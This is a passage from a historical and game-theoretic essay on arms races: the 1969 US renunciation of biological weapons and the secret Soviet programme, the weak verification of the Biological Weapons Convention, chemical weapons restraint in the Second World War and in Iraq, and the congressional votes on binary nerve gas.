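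*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) repeats the 2004 game over many periods and finds an opposing effect, in which the fear of starting a race restrains a government from building because doing so may provoke a peaceful rival into building permanently. Balsgaard thinks this helps explain why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. In his model, cooperation becomes less likely as the share of states that would never arm grows, because an aggressive state then has less retaliation to fear.

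### Uncertainty about which game it is

In these models, a government doubts its rival's motives, but it may also be unsure about the weapons themselves. If new missiles give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, two peaceful governments may face a prisoner's dilemma. Without that advantage, the same governments are in an assurance game. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, model two countries that each receive a slightly inaccurate reading of the balance between attack and defence.

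Suppose that readings below zero indicate a prisoner's dilemma, readings above zero indicate an assurance game, and no reading is off by more than one point. A country that reads −1 or lower knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms. A country with a slightly higher reading knows that its rival is about as likely to have a lower reading as a higher one. If it needs more than a 50% chance of restraint before it will refrain, it arms too. The same reasoning then applies to each higher reading, so in the only equilibrium both countries arm at every reading.

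This happens even when both sides are certain that they are in an assurance game and that the other is certain too. At a high enough reading, doubt remains only many levels up in the chain of what A thinks B thinks A thinks. Real officials do not reason through so many levels, and Acharya and Ramsay present the device as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them. The result also fails if a country will refrain on much less trust. In practice, a shared belief in the benefits of restraint may not be enough if each side suspects that the other is a little less convinced.

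Talk helps less here than in Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model. Acharya and Ramsay show that it changes nothing if only one country can speak and has a fixed list of possible messages. They also find conditions in which two-way talk with two possible messages fails. Talk can do more in the 2004 model because a message can reveal something about the sender's own costs, which are independent of its rival's. Here, both countries are trying to estimate the same military fact, and neither can remove the other's doubts by describing its own estimate.

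### The hawkish account

All these explanations assume that peaceful governments frighten each other. Hawks on both sides of the Cold War thought the fear was justified because the rival wanted to expand, and that arms kept the peace by making the consequences of an attack too severe. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume the first view and so cannot settle the argument. In a later bargaining model, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), they find that toughness provokes toughness when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness makes the opponent more likely to back down. Nuclear war would be devastating, which supports the hawks' view unless a first strike could disarm the enemy.

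Andrew Kydd formalized the hawkish view in *Arms Races and Arms Control: Modeling the Hawk Perspective* (2000). Fearon groups it with models in which states arm once and then decide whether to attack. In such models, building weapons can reveal what talk cannot, such as how much a state wants new territory or how great the losses it would accept in war. On this account, states can learn from a race who is willing to resist, and an agreement signed too early would prevent them from finding out.

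Fearon's own model includes a case that fits the hawkish account. One state wants only security and the other wants territory. If only the peaceful state builds, the race ends peacefully, but if only the greedy state builds, it attacks or extorts concessions. On average the peaceful state builds more, because the greedy one gains nothing from an army it won't be able to use. An observer who judged by the number of weapons would therefore mistake the peaceful state for the aggressor.

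In a 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs took the hawkish view that Moscow would make no real concessions until it believed that refusing them put its own regime at risk. In January 1956 Radford told the Council that American strength was the sole reason the climate for disarmament talks had become relatively favourable. By his own account, the policy of strength had worked. A hawk who had armed to get a better agreement would have sought one at that point, as Reagan did in 1987. Radford advised against making the offer, which is hard to explain unless he did not trust the Soviets to keep any agreement or did not want one at all.

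## Biological weapons: unilateral US renunciation and secret Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, which spread disease or the poisons that living things make, without asking for a Soviet promise in return. About two years later Soviet leaders approved a secret programme to develop more advanced biological weapons, and in April 1972 both governments signed a treaty banning such weapons. The United States disarmed while the Soviet Union expanded its programme, which suggests that they wanted different things, because two countries in the same prisoner's dilemma would both have armed.

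### The American arsenal and the review of 1969

The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker describes the arsenal in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). By the late 1960s the US Army had two kinds of lethal bacteria (anthrax and tularemia), three microbes meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, one lethal and one incapacitating. It had loaded them into bomblets and spray tanks and kept them refrigerated at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In 1964 American forces ran 20 night trials over the Pacific, in which a jet released bacteria upwind of caged monkeys on tugboats up to 100 miles away. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

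The Pentagon asked for the review that ended the programme. On 30 April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes and wanted a study at once. Kissinger agreed, and the order for a study went out on 28 May. Wampler (2001) collects the main papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. That summer Laird told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together. Summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that his department was then late with its contribution to the study.

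The National Security Council staff condensed the study into ten top-secret pages for a meeting on 30 October and gave the president four choices on biological weapons.

| Option | The staff's assessment | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full arsenal | Programmes would have to grow; unacceptable political cost and no military gain to offset it | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only incapacitating germs | High political cost; of possible use only against poor countries' forces | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
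| Research for attack and defence | High political cost; doubtful use in attack | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | A very limited programme would be enough | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

Minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) show that the officials at the meeting asked for a revised paper that would treat biological and chemical weapons separately and cover a British draft treaty on biological weapons.

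Nixon chose the fourth option. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger informed the government that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. The memorandum does not make these steps conditional on Soviet behaviour. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins.

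### Why Washington gave them up

The council staff mainly argued that biological weapons added nothing useful to a nuclear arsenal. The United States would have to recognise an epidemic as an attack, strike back, and then wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff also called the agents unreliable and hard to confine to a target.

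Tucker rejects the claim that the weapons were unreliable. Field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none of the stockpiled agents spread from person to person, so they could not have caused the global epidemics that Nixon warned about. He finds it more plausible that American planners knew how well the weapons worked and feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. Nixon may have called them useless in the hope of discouraging other countries from developing them.

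This may explain some of the public wording, but it explains much less of the secret papers, which had no foreign readers to mislead. A biological weapon can also work well and still be of little use to a country with hydrogen bombs. The staff's points about delay and redundancy would have held even if the clouds of agent had drifted as planned.

The Vietnam War gave Nixon a political reason to renounce biological weapons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of herbicides and tear gas there, and Tucker thinks Nixon may have wanted to deflect them while keeping the option to modernise chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more than biological ones. The terms of the decision fit this reading, since Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides from his renunciation. He also wanted credit. According to Wampler,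 the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

Scientists supplied some of the arguments. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, sent him studies of the weapons' high risks and limited uses. An outside group wanted a thorough study and a public debate before the administration announced its position, according to a letter to Kissinger dated 25 August 1969 (Meselson CBW Archive, 1969). Inside the government, a panel of science advisers had recommended destroying the stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, repeated the recommendation to Kissinger in October and urged him to publicize the decision widely.

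Bargaining between departments helped too. In 1955 the Pentagon's leaders had fought Stassen's disarmament plans. This time Laird, the defense secretary, proposed giving up the weapons and the State Department's advisers backed him, which left the Joint Chiefs with no ally for an offensive biological programme. Laird insisted that biological and chemical weapons were separate subjects, so he could give up the biological programme, which he valued less, and protect the chemical one from the same criticism.

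### Whether this was harmony

This was a harmony game only if Washington preferred restraint both when the Soviet Union held back (R above T) and when it armed (S above P). Officials rarely write down both comparisons, but the council staff came close to doing so.

They thought that if someone attacked the United States with germs, retaliation in kind could not be timely or effective and would probably achieve no military objective. Public health measures and better warning devices might help. A stockpile would therefore have been of little use even against an armed rival, and it was a political liability, so the United States was better off giving up the weapons alone than if both sides kept them (S was above P).

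The staff saw one case in which arming alone might help the US, which was using incapacitating germs first against a poor country that had no defences and could not retaliate. They did not think this justified the political damage, and no agency except perhaps the Joint Chiefs wanted the option. This ranks mutual restraint (R) above arming alone (T).

There is another possible reading. Washington may have been an assurance player that trusted Moscow to refrain, since the staff did believe that no country regarded biological weapons as important to its security. But their case did not depend on this belief. There was also a later test. Around 1990 Washington learned from a defector how large the Soviet programme was. It protested in private and pressed for access to the laboratories, but it did not rebuild its own arsenal, as an assurance player would have been tempted to do. (The test is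 imperfect because the Soviet Union was by then close to collapse.)

In the same decision, Nixon kept a stockpile of lethal gas for retaliation. The argument for keeping it was that a gas attack forces soldiers into masks and heavy clothing, and a reply in kind would force the attacker into them too. So on the same day, the same government ranked P above S for gas and S above P for germs, which a general enthusiasm for disarmament can't explain. These rankings also depended on what other weapons the United States had, and a country without nuclear weapons could reasonably have ranked the outcomes differently.

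American restraint was not quite complete. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses when it was needed to plan defences. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had breached the ban by keeping a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### A treaty without inspectors

Until 1969, diplomats dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain, which no longer had a biological programme, then proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The split suited Washington, which wanted to keep its chemical weapons. The council staff had pointed out that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited itself to defensive research, so Nixon's decision removed the main American obstacle. Moscow at first opposed the split but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers negotiated the final text, according to *The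 Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They may still do research, which the British draft would have banned. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says the superpowers also removed provisions for on-site verification. This probably overstates what Britain had proposed, which was mainly that the UN secretary-general should investigate complaints of biological weapons use. Britain's plan did not include regular laboratory inspections. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

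The American payoffs help explain why Washington accepted such weak verification. Inspections matter most to a state that would arm if it caught its rival cheating. The United States had decided not to arm in either case, so inspections were less useful to it. American officials also doubted that inspections could detect much. In the council staff's view, virtually any industrial country could make the agents, and many of the same methods and machines are used to make medicines and vaccines. Soviet leaders had a simpler reason to avoid inspections, because they had just decided to break the treaty.

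### How Moscow decided to expand

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), Raymond Zilinskas tried to explain the Soviet decision, as a counterpart to Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's 2009 study of Nixon's decision. He drew largely on interviews that he and Milton Leitenberg had conducted for their 2012 history of the Soviet programme.

Zilinskas has much less evidence about the Soviet decision than there is about Nixon's. The Soviet papers on it are still classified, and the officers who ran the programme have either said nothing or denied that it was offensive. Most of what historians know comes from scientists at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work under military control. Even its managers lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership had approved the programme. American researchers interviewed many former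 Soviet military planners about strategy in the early 1990s, but the two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological". Zilinskas therefore has to infer motives, and he often writes "probably" and "likely".

The Soviet biological weapons programme, begun in 1928, was stagnating by the late 1960s. Many of the Defence Ministry's highest officials believed that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later claimed that the high command had considered closing it. Around the time of Nixon's review, then, some Soviet officers held much the same view of these weapons as the council staff in Washington. Soviet biology was also far behind. Until 1964 the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and many of his followers still ran laboratories years later.

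Two men were mainly responsible for reviving the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a chemist who had joined the Communist Party at 28 and become one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. He followed Western work on genetic engineering, the transfer of genes from one organism to another, and feared that Soviet science would fall hopelessly behind. The quickest way to get money was to offer the army something. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute before he defected in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to say that the country needed the new techniques for biological weapons. He reportedly modelled the letter on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme. Pasechnik had not read the letter but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

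Colleagues also remembered Ovchinnikov saying that the party would give nothing for ten new medicines but full support for one weapon, though he may never have said it. But several scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and control over research money.

The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the army's biological programme since the 1950s. He had to defend it against officers who thought it had produced nothing. Genetic engineering gave him a reason to expect better results, and he could point to the threat that the Americans might already be using it.

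Soviet procurement offered few chances to stop such a proposal. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked military questions and left them to the defence minister. The General Staff both assessed the foreign threat and chose the weapons to meet it. Military intelligence (the GRU) routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped win funding. Once Brezhnev let it be known that he favoured a plan, officials told one another that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without argument. The programme was also more secret than the nuclear one, so most people who might have objected never heard of it. In this two-level game, the domestic group whose consent mattered was tiny and included the people who stood to gain.

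Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971. A top-secret order set up Biopreparat. A public order followed in 1974 to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which many of the biologists had wanted all along.

The generals may have had military reasons as well. They expected to come out worse in a nuclear war with the United States, and contagious diseases could have killed many of the American survivors, making the two countries' recoveries more equal. Germs might also have offset the much larger population of China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. But Zilinskas pieced these plans together from the guesses of scientists who had talked to officers. The weapons also lagged far behind the research. Genetically engineered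 strains were ready only around 1990, and the armed forces stockpiled older, unmodified ones until then. A military that urgently needed the new weapons would presumably have hurried more. The delay is easier to understand if much of the programme's support came from people who wanted the research.

### Were Soviet leaders misinformed?

Perhaps the Soviet Union would have stopped its biological weapons program if its leaders had believed Nixon's renunciation. In that case it was in an assurance game, and the race continued for lack of trust.

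The Soviets certainly distrusted the United States. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that they had to do the same. The usual story was that the Pentagon had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. American publications may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain peoples. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers, who were used to censorship, would have read it as a sign of official policy.

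American intelligence also deliberately encouraged the distrust. In the 1960s the FBI and the US Army ran an operation called Shocker, in which they passed false information about chemical weapons to Soviet intelligence. Some of the documents concerned botulinum toxin. They also misled Moscow about which germs the army was studying, using other channels that included Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer working for the Americans. After November 1969 they added the claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological programme. The campaign lasted until mid-1971, when the FBI described it to a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the National Security Council. It is still unclear whether anyone then told Moscow that the story was false.

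In an assurance game, this campaign could have been disastrous. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), a state refrains from arming if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Suppose Nixon's announcement had raised the Soviet estimate to 60% and the false reports had then cut it to 40%. The Soviet government would then have armed instead of disarming, even though the Americans were destroying their stocks.

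But nobody has shown that the campaign affected the decision. The available Politburo papers and the accounts of the scientists' appeal do not mention it, and none of the former participants interviewed had heard of it. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because the main files are still closed. Zilinskas thinks that senior KGB and GRU officials had access to raw intelligence and must have known that the American programme had ended. If so, the false reports may have helped Smirnov win over sceptical generals while the people who passed them on knew they were false.

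Soviet behaviour also fits poorly with fear of an American programme. A top-secret decree of August 1967 described that programme as extensive and successful and called for Soviet preparations to match it. Yet the Soviet effort stagnated while the American programme existed, then expanded after the Americans ended theirs. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described Moscow's signature of the treaty as a deliberate deception. He said the military told Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko to sign because, without international controls, nobody would know. Defectors have reasons to tell their new hosts such stories, but his account fits the Soviet expansion that followed.

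In 1986 the Politburo realised that a future chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors into the country. It began planning to destroy the biological stockpiles and the machinery for filling weapons, but it let advanced research continue. It was preparing to hide the evidence, whereas a government that had armed only out of fear could have used the inspections to settle its doubts about the Americans. Secrecy was also part of the weapons' appeal, because an enemy that did not know about the new strains could not prepare vaccines or treatments. That advantage gave Moscow a reason to arm even if it was sure Washington had stopped (T > R).

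The false reports may therefore have made the expansion easier to sell, but Soviet leaders would probably have approved it anyway.

### The payoffs that fit both decisions

The table gives each government's ranking of the outcomes, with 4 for the best. The American number comes first in each cell.

| | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
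| **United States arms** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

The United States does better by refraining, whether the Soviet Union refrains (4 against 3) or arms (2 against 1). The Soviet Union does better by arming, whether the United States refrains (4 against 2) or arms (3 against 1). The only equilibrium is the top right cell, where the United States refrains and the Soviet Union arms, as happened. The United States has the preferences of a player in a harmony game, while the Soviet Union has those of a player in deadlock.

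We are least sure of the Soviet ranking of mutual arming (3) above mutual restraint (2). It fits Smirnov and the biologists, who benefited from a programme whatever the Americans did and could defend it more easily if the Americans had one too. The Politburo, which had to pay for the programme, may have preferred that neither side have one. If we swap the two numbers, the Soviet side has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma player, but arming is still its dominant strategy and the outcome is the same.

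A symmetric prisoner's dilemma describes neither government well. In that game, disarming alone is the worst outcome, so the United States would have kept its weapons until it had a treaty it could enforce. Moscow would have armed partly to protect itself, but there is little sign that it needed protection from American biological weapons. Chicken does not fit the American decision well either, although it can end with one side armed and the other not, as happened here. In chicken, the side that gives way would rather be the only one armed, and it gives way because it expects its rival to arm. American officials in 1969 did not want to be the only ones armed and did not expect a large Soviet programme.

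The payoffs also show why the threat of retaliation in kind, the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, would have failed. Washington had concluded that biological weapons would not help it even against an armed enemy, so a threat to rebuild them would not have been credible. Detection also took 17 years, from the signing of the treaty to Pasechnik's defection. If Moscow had prisoner's dilemma payoffs of T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, and faced certain retaliation after 17 years, it would have kept the treaty only if it valued each year's payoff at 96% or more of the previous year's.

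Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, called Nixon's decision naive and one of the great failures of recent politics because the Soviet Union went on to cheat. Tucker thinks this is too harsh, since many more countries would probably have wanted biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Regis's criticism also holds only if an American stockpile would have made Americans safer or forced Moscow to stop. The United States did lose something when Moscow cheated (the difference between 4 and 2 in the table), but keeping its own weapons could not have recovered the loss.

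### Compliance and verification since 1992

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he ordered the programme to end. That September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its biological weapons facilities. American and British teams then visited some sites, but the Defence Ministry never opened its own institutes. After Vladimir Putin came to power, the Russian government again claimed that all Soviet work had been defensive.

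In 2016 three military institutes were still closed to outsiders. Zilinskas feared that Russia might start a new programme there, partly because in a 2012 article Putin had listed "genetic" weapons among the arms of the future. He acknowledged that nobody outside the institutes could know what they were doing. The US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme. Neither government can settle the matter through the treaty.

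Attempts to add inspections to the treaty have not succeeded. In the 1990s its members set up a negotiating group, open to all of them, to consider verification measures and draft a legally binding agreement (Dando and Whitby, 2025). The United States rejected the resulting draft in July 2001. The Bush administration doubted that the measures would catch cheats and worried that they would expose business secrets and US biodefence research. By then the United States had its own laboratories to protect from inspectors, a reason to refuse that it had hardly had in 1972.

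The convention still has no inspectors in 2026, although its members agreed in December 2022 to discuss compliance and verification again. In January 2025 Dando and Whitby thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and that an effective system would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

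## Chemical weapons: non-use, domestic opposition and a verified ban

Unlike biological weapons, chemical weapons are subject to international inspections. They are poisons such as chlorine, which damages the lungs, mustard gas, which burns the skin and eyes, and nerve agents, which can stop a victim's breathing within minutes. A government has to decide whether to use them in war, make more, and keep those it has, and its answers often differ. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States built up large stocks but never used them on each other's armies. After 1969 the United States stopped making chemical weapons but kept its stockpile for decades. Each choice therefore needs its own payoffs R, T, S and P. In the choice about use, for example, T is the payoff to a state that uses chemical weapons when its opponent does not.

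### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or keeping them. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind and were bound only toward other members. In practice they promised not to use the weapons first, and they kept stockpiles to punish anyone who did.

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the ban owed a lot to luck. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 outlawed shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anybody had built one, largely because they thought the ban hardly mattered. After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries and gas warfare lobbies exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed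 through a complete ban on first use, although a panel of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats at Geneva reused its clause on gas.

The United States signed the protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975. Senator David Reed had argued in the ratification hearings that gas was more humane than shrapnel and bayonets because it might blind enemy soldiers for an hour instead of killing them.

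### Why the powers held back from gas

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but both expected gas warfare and prepared for it. The United States made about 146,000 tons of chemical agents between 1940 and 1945 and used none in combat, according to the U.S. Department of War's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*. Italy had gassed Ethiopians in 1936 and Japan gassed Chinese troops, but neither used gas against an enemy well equipped to retaliate in kind. The Axis powers were presumably deterred by the knowledge that their enemies had gas, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy.

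This deterrence account fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma well. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2), restraint is the better choice if a government gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. A secret weapons programme can go unnoticed for years, but soldiers notice a gas attack within hours, so an attacker would get T for a few days at most. Almost any government would be patient enough to meet that condition.

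In Germany's case, deterrence rested partly on a mistake. German chemists had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the 1930s, and by the end of the war Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Allies had nothing comparable and did not know the agents existed. But when Hitler asked about them in 1943, Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, reportedly told him that the Allies could probably make them too, and in larger quantities, because the basic chemistry had appeared in scientific journals. The story comes from postwar German testimony. If it is true, Hitler overestimated how bad mutual gas warfare (P) would be for Germany. In Plous's perceptual dilemma, errors about a rival lead both sides to arm, but this error encouraged restraint.

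Germany also had practical reasons not to use chemical weapons. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) points out that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began, and that raw materials grew scarce. He thinks fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

Germany became more cautious about gas in the spring of 1945, according to Legro's (1994) *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. Deterrence should have failed by then, because a regime that expects to be gone within weeks has almost no future to protect and so less reason to fear retaliation. But Germany gave chemical stocks priority for scarce transport to prevent any incident that the Allies could treat as a pretext. When an accident at a depot on 18 April contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres, the high command recommended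 telling the Allies where the chemical sites were, though Hitler refused. Individual officers still had futures to protect and might face war crimes trials, so this is not a perfect test of deterrence.

### Military culture or taboo

Legro's own explanation, which he extended in his 1995 book *Cooperation Under Fire*, is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. German commanders wanted fast movement and encirclement, and gas slowed troops and clogged supply lines. British army officers remembered gas as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists into their affairs. The Royal Air Force was better suited to using it but preferred high explosives and incendiaries. When British planners studied gas again in July 1944, the chiefs of staff did not want to give up any ordinary bomb loads for it.

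To test the idea, Legro looked at accidents and ambiguous reports, which gave each side an excuse to escalate.

- In September 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at the Jaslo bridge and killed several Germans. The German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, which was correct, and stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their commanders conceded that there might have been a single gas bomb and took no action.
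- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. By Legro's account, about 1,000 civilians and many soldiers and sailors were among the casualties. The Allies first tried to cover up the release, then announced that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.
- At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied chemical depot and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

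Britain and Germany had also wanted to avoid bombing cities, and both could retaliate. But after German aircraft bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. Legro argues that this happened because the Royal Air Force believed in bombing enemy cities, whereas no major service in either country believed in using gas.

The comparison is the best evidence for Legro's view, because deterrence alone doesn't explain why one limit held and the other broke. The British papers on gas are more ambiguous. In 1940 the War Office suppressed reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, partly because a public threat might show Germany that Britain feared a gas war. In 1942 it ignored Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable. Fear of retaliation seems to explain both decisions. Legro replies that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against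 Japan in 1944, when India was no longer at risk.

Price (1997), in *The chemical weapons taboo*, put more weight on a rule that had made gas unacceptable among countries that considered themselves civilised. Price and Tannenwald ask why governments should fear retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which could do more harm. They also list wars in which armies did not use lethal gas although the enemy could not have retaliated with it, including the Korean War and the French war in Algeria. Their best-known example is the American campaign against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective.

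That example is less clear than they suggest. Until Germany surrendered, using gas in the Pacific could have started gas warfare in Europe. After that the risk was smaller, and in May 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, suggested using gas on the remaining pockets of Japanese resistance. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using gas against Japan, but only 24% wanted to use it first, while 67% wanted it for retaliation. Most of these men accepted a rule against using gas first, but few opposed using it at all.

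*Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a post on the history blog ACOUP, offers a simpler explanation, that modern armies avoid gas because it doesn't work well for the way they fight. This fits German doctrine. But British tests in December 1939 found that gas could be a weapon of great value, and Price and Tannenwald note that other armies often judged it useful too.

An assurance game that needed little trust fits Britain and Germany best. Both governments meant to refrain from using gas if the other did (R > T) and to reply with gas if attacked with it (P > S). In such a game, the trust needed for restraint falls as R − T grows and as P − S shrinks. Gas was a burden even to an army that used it alone, which made R − T larger, and either side could punish a gas attack with conventional bombs, which made P − S smaller. With R − T = 3 and P − S = 1, for example, each side needs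 only 25% confidence that the other will refrain. A commander could therefore become much less sure of the enemy after an alarming report and still have good reason to wait.

### Iraq's attacks on Iran

The war between Iraq and Iran in the 1980s is a useful test of deterrence because Iran could not retaliate with chemical weapons when Iraq began using them. Iraq used mustard gas from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984, and injured or killed tens of thousands of Iranians. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed perhaps 5,000 people. In 1991 Iraq fought a coalition led by the United States, which had warned of severe retaliation. Saddam Hussein still had chemical weapons, but he did not use them against coalition troops.

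The contrast supports the deterrence account better than any evidence from the Second World War, because the same ruler behaved differently towards a weak enemy and a strong one. It also shows that Iraq preferred using gas alone to mutual restraint (T > R), so it did not have an assurance player's preferences. Gas also suited Iraq's tactics, because its troops often held fixed lines against massed infantry.

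The taboo did little to protect Iranian soldiers, but it affected what Iraq would admit. According to Price and Tannenwald, Iraq did not acknowledge using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it endorsed the general ban and claimed an exception for defending its territory. The wars on their list show that an enemy's inability to retaliate does not by itself lead to gas attacks, because an army also has to want to use gas.

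### The fight in Congress over binary weapons

The United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, the year Nixon gave up biological ones. Protests over Vietnam and a nerve gas accident at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had turned many people against the programme. The army stopped production partly to calm environmental fears, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War*, a paper in favour of new weapons. The army also hoped to switch to binary weapons, whose two chemicals form nerve gas only when they mix on the way to the target. In 1975 it asked for money to build a binary plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

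Diplomats meanwhile began to negotiate a ban. By August 1979, American and Soviet negotiators broadly agreed on which chemicals to cover and on ways to check compliance, including on-site inspection (Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). But progress was slow, and pressure to rearm was growing in Washington.

The Reagan administration wanted the new weapons to deter a Soviet gas attack and to make Moscow negotiate. AUSA's *The "Moral High Ground" of Chemical Weapons Has Been A Loser*, a 1986 paper from an association that supports the army, argued that nearly two decades of relying on talks had produced no matching Soviet step. Opponents wanted to pursue a treaty and doubted that the weapons worked. John Porter, an Illinois Republican who led them in the House, said congressional auditors considered the Bigeye nerve gas bomb the worst-performing weapon they had ever evaluated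 (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

Congress split almost evenly. In July 1983, Vice President George Bush broke a tie in the Senate to approve $130 million for Bigeye bombs and nerve gas shells, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*. NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas* reported that he broke another tie in November. The following May, Reagan wrote to the House that he shared its revulsion at such weapons but needed them, and the House rejected the spending, according to the Michigan Daily's *House rejects new nerve gas spending plan* (1984). The table adds roll calls from Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

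| Date | Chamber and question | Vote | Winning side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 1982 | Senate: set aside a plan to buy protective equipment instead | 49–45 | Supporters of production | Voteview |
| 15 June 1983 | House: allow limited binary production | 202–216 | Opponents | Voteview |
| November 1983 | Senate: keep binary funds | 46–46, tie broken by Bush | Supporters | NZPA-Reuter |
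| 17 May 1984 | House: refuse a $95 million purchase | 247–179 | Opponents | Michigan Daily |
| 19 June 1985 | House: amend a proposal to delay production until late 1987 | 223–196 | Supporters | Voteview |
| 13 August 1986 | House: delay binary purchases until October 1987 | 210–209 | Opponents | Voteview |
| 19 May 1987 | House: forbid the assembly of binary weapons | 191–230 | Supporters | Voteview |

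In June 1985 the House authorised $124.5 million for chemical weapons, a breakthrough for the administration. "I have President Reagan's tire tracks down my back," Porter said, according to TIME's *Money for Chemical Warfare*. Four months later the House Appropriations Committee voted to remove all the money from the spending bill, a separate stage of the budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Delete Chemical Weapons Funds* (1985). Congress eventually allowed some production on conditions. Reagan sent the required certification on 19 October 1987, and production began in December.

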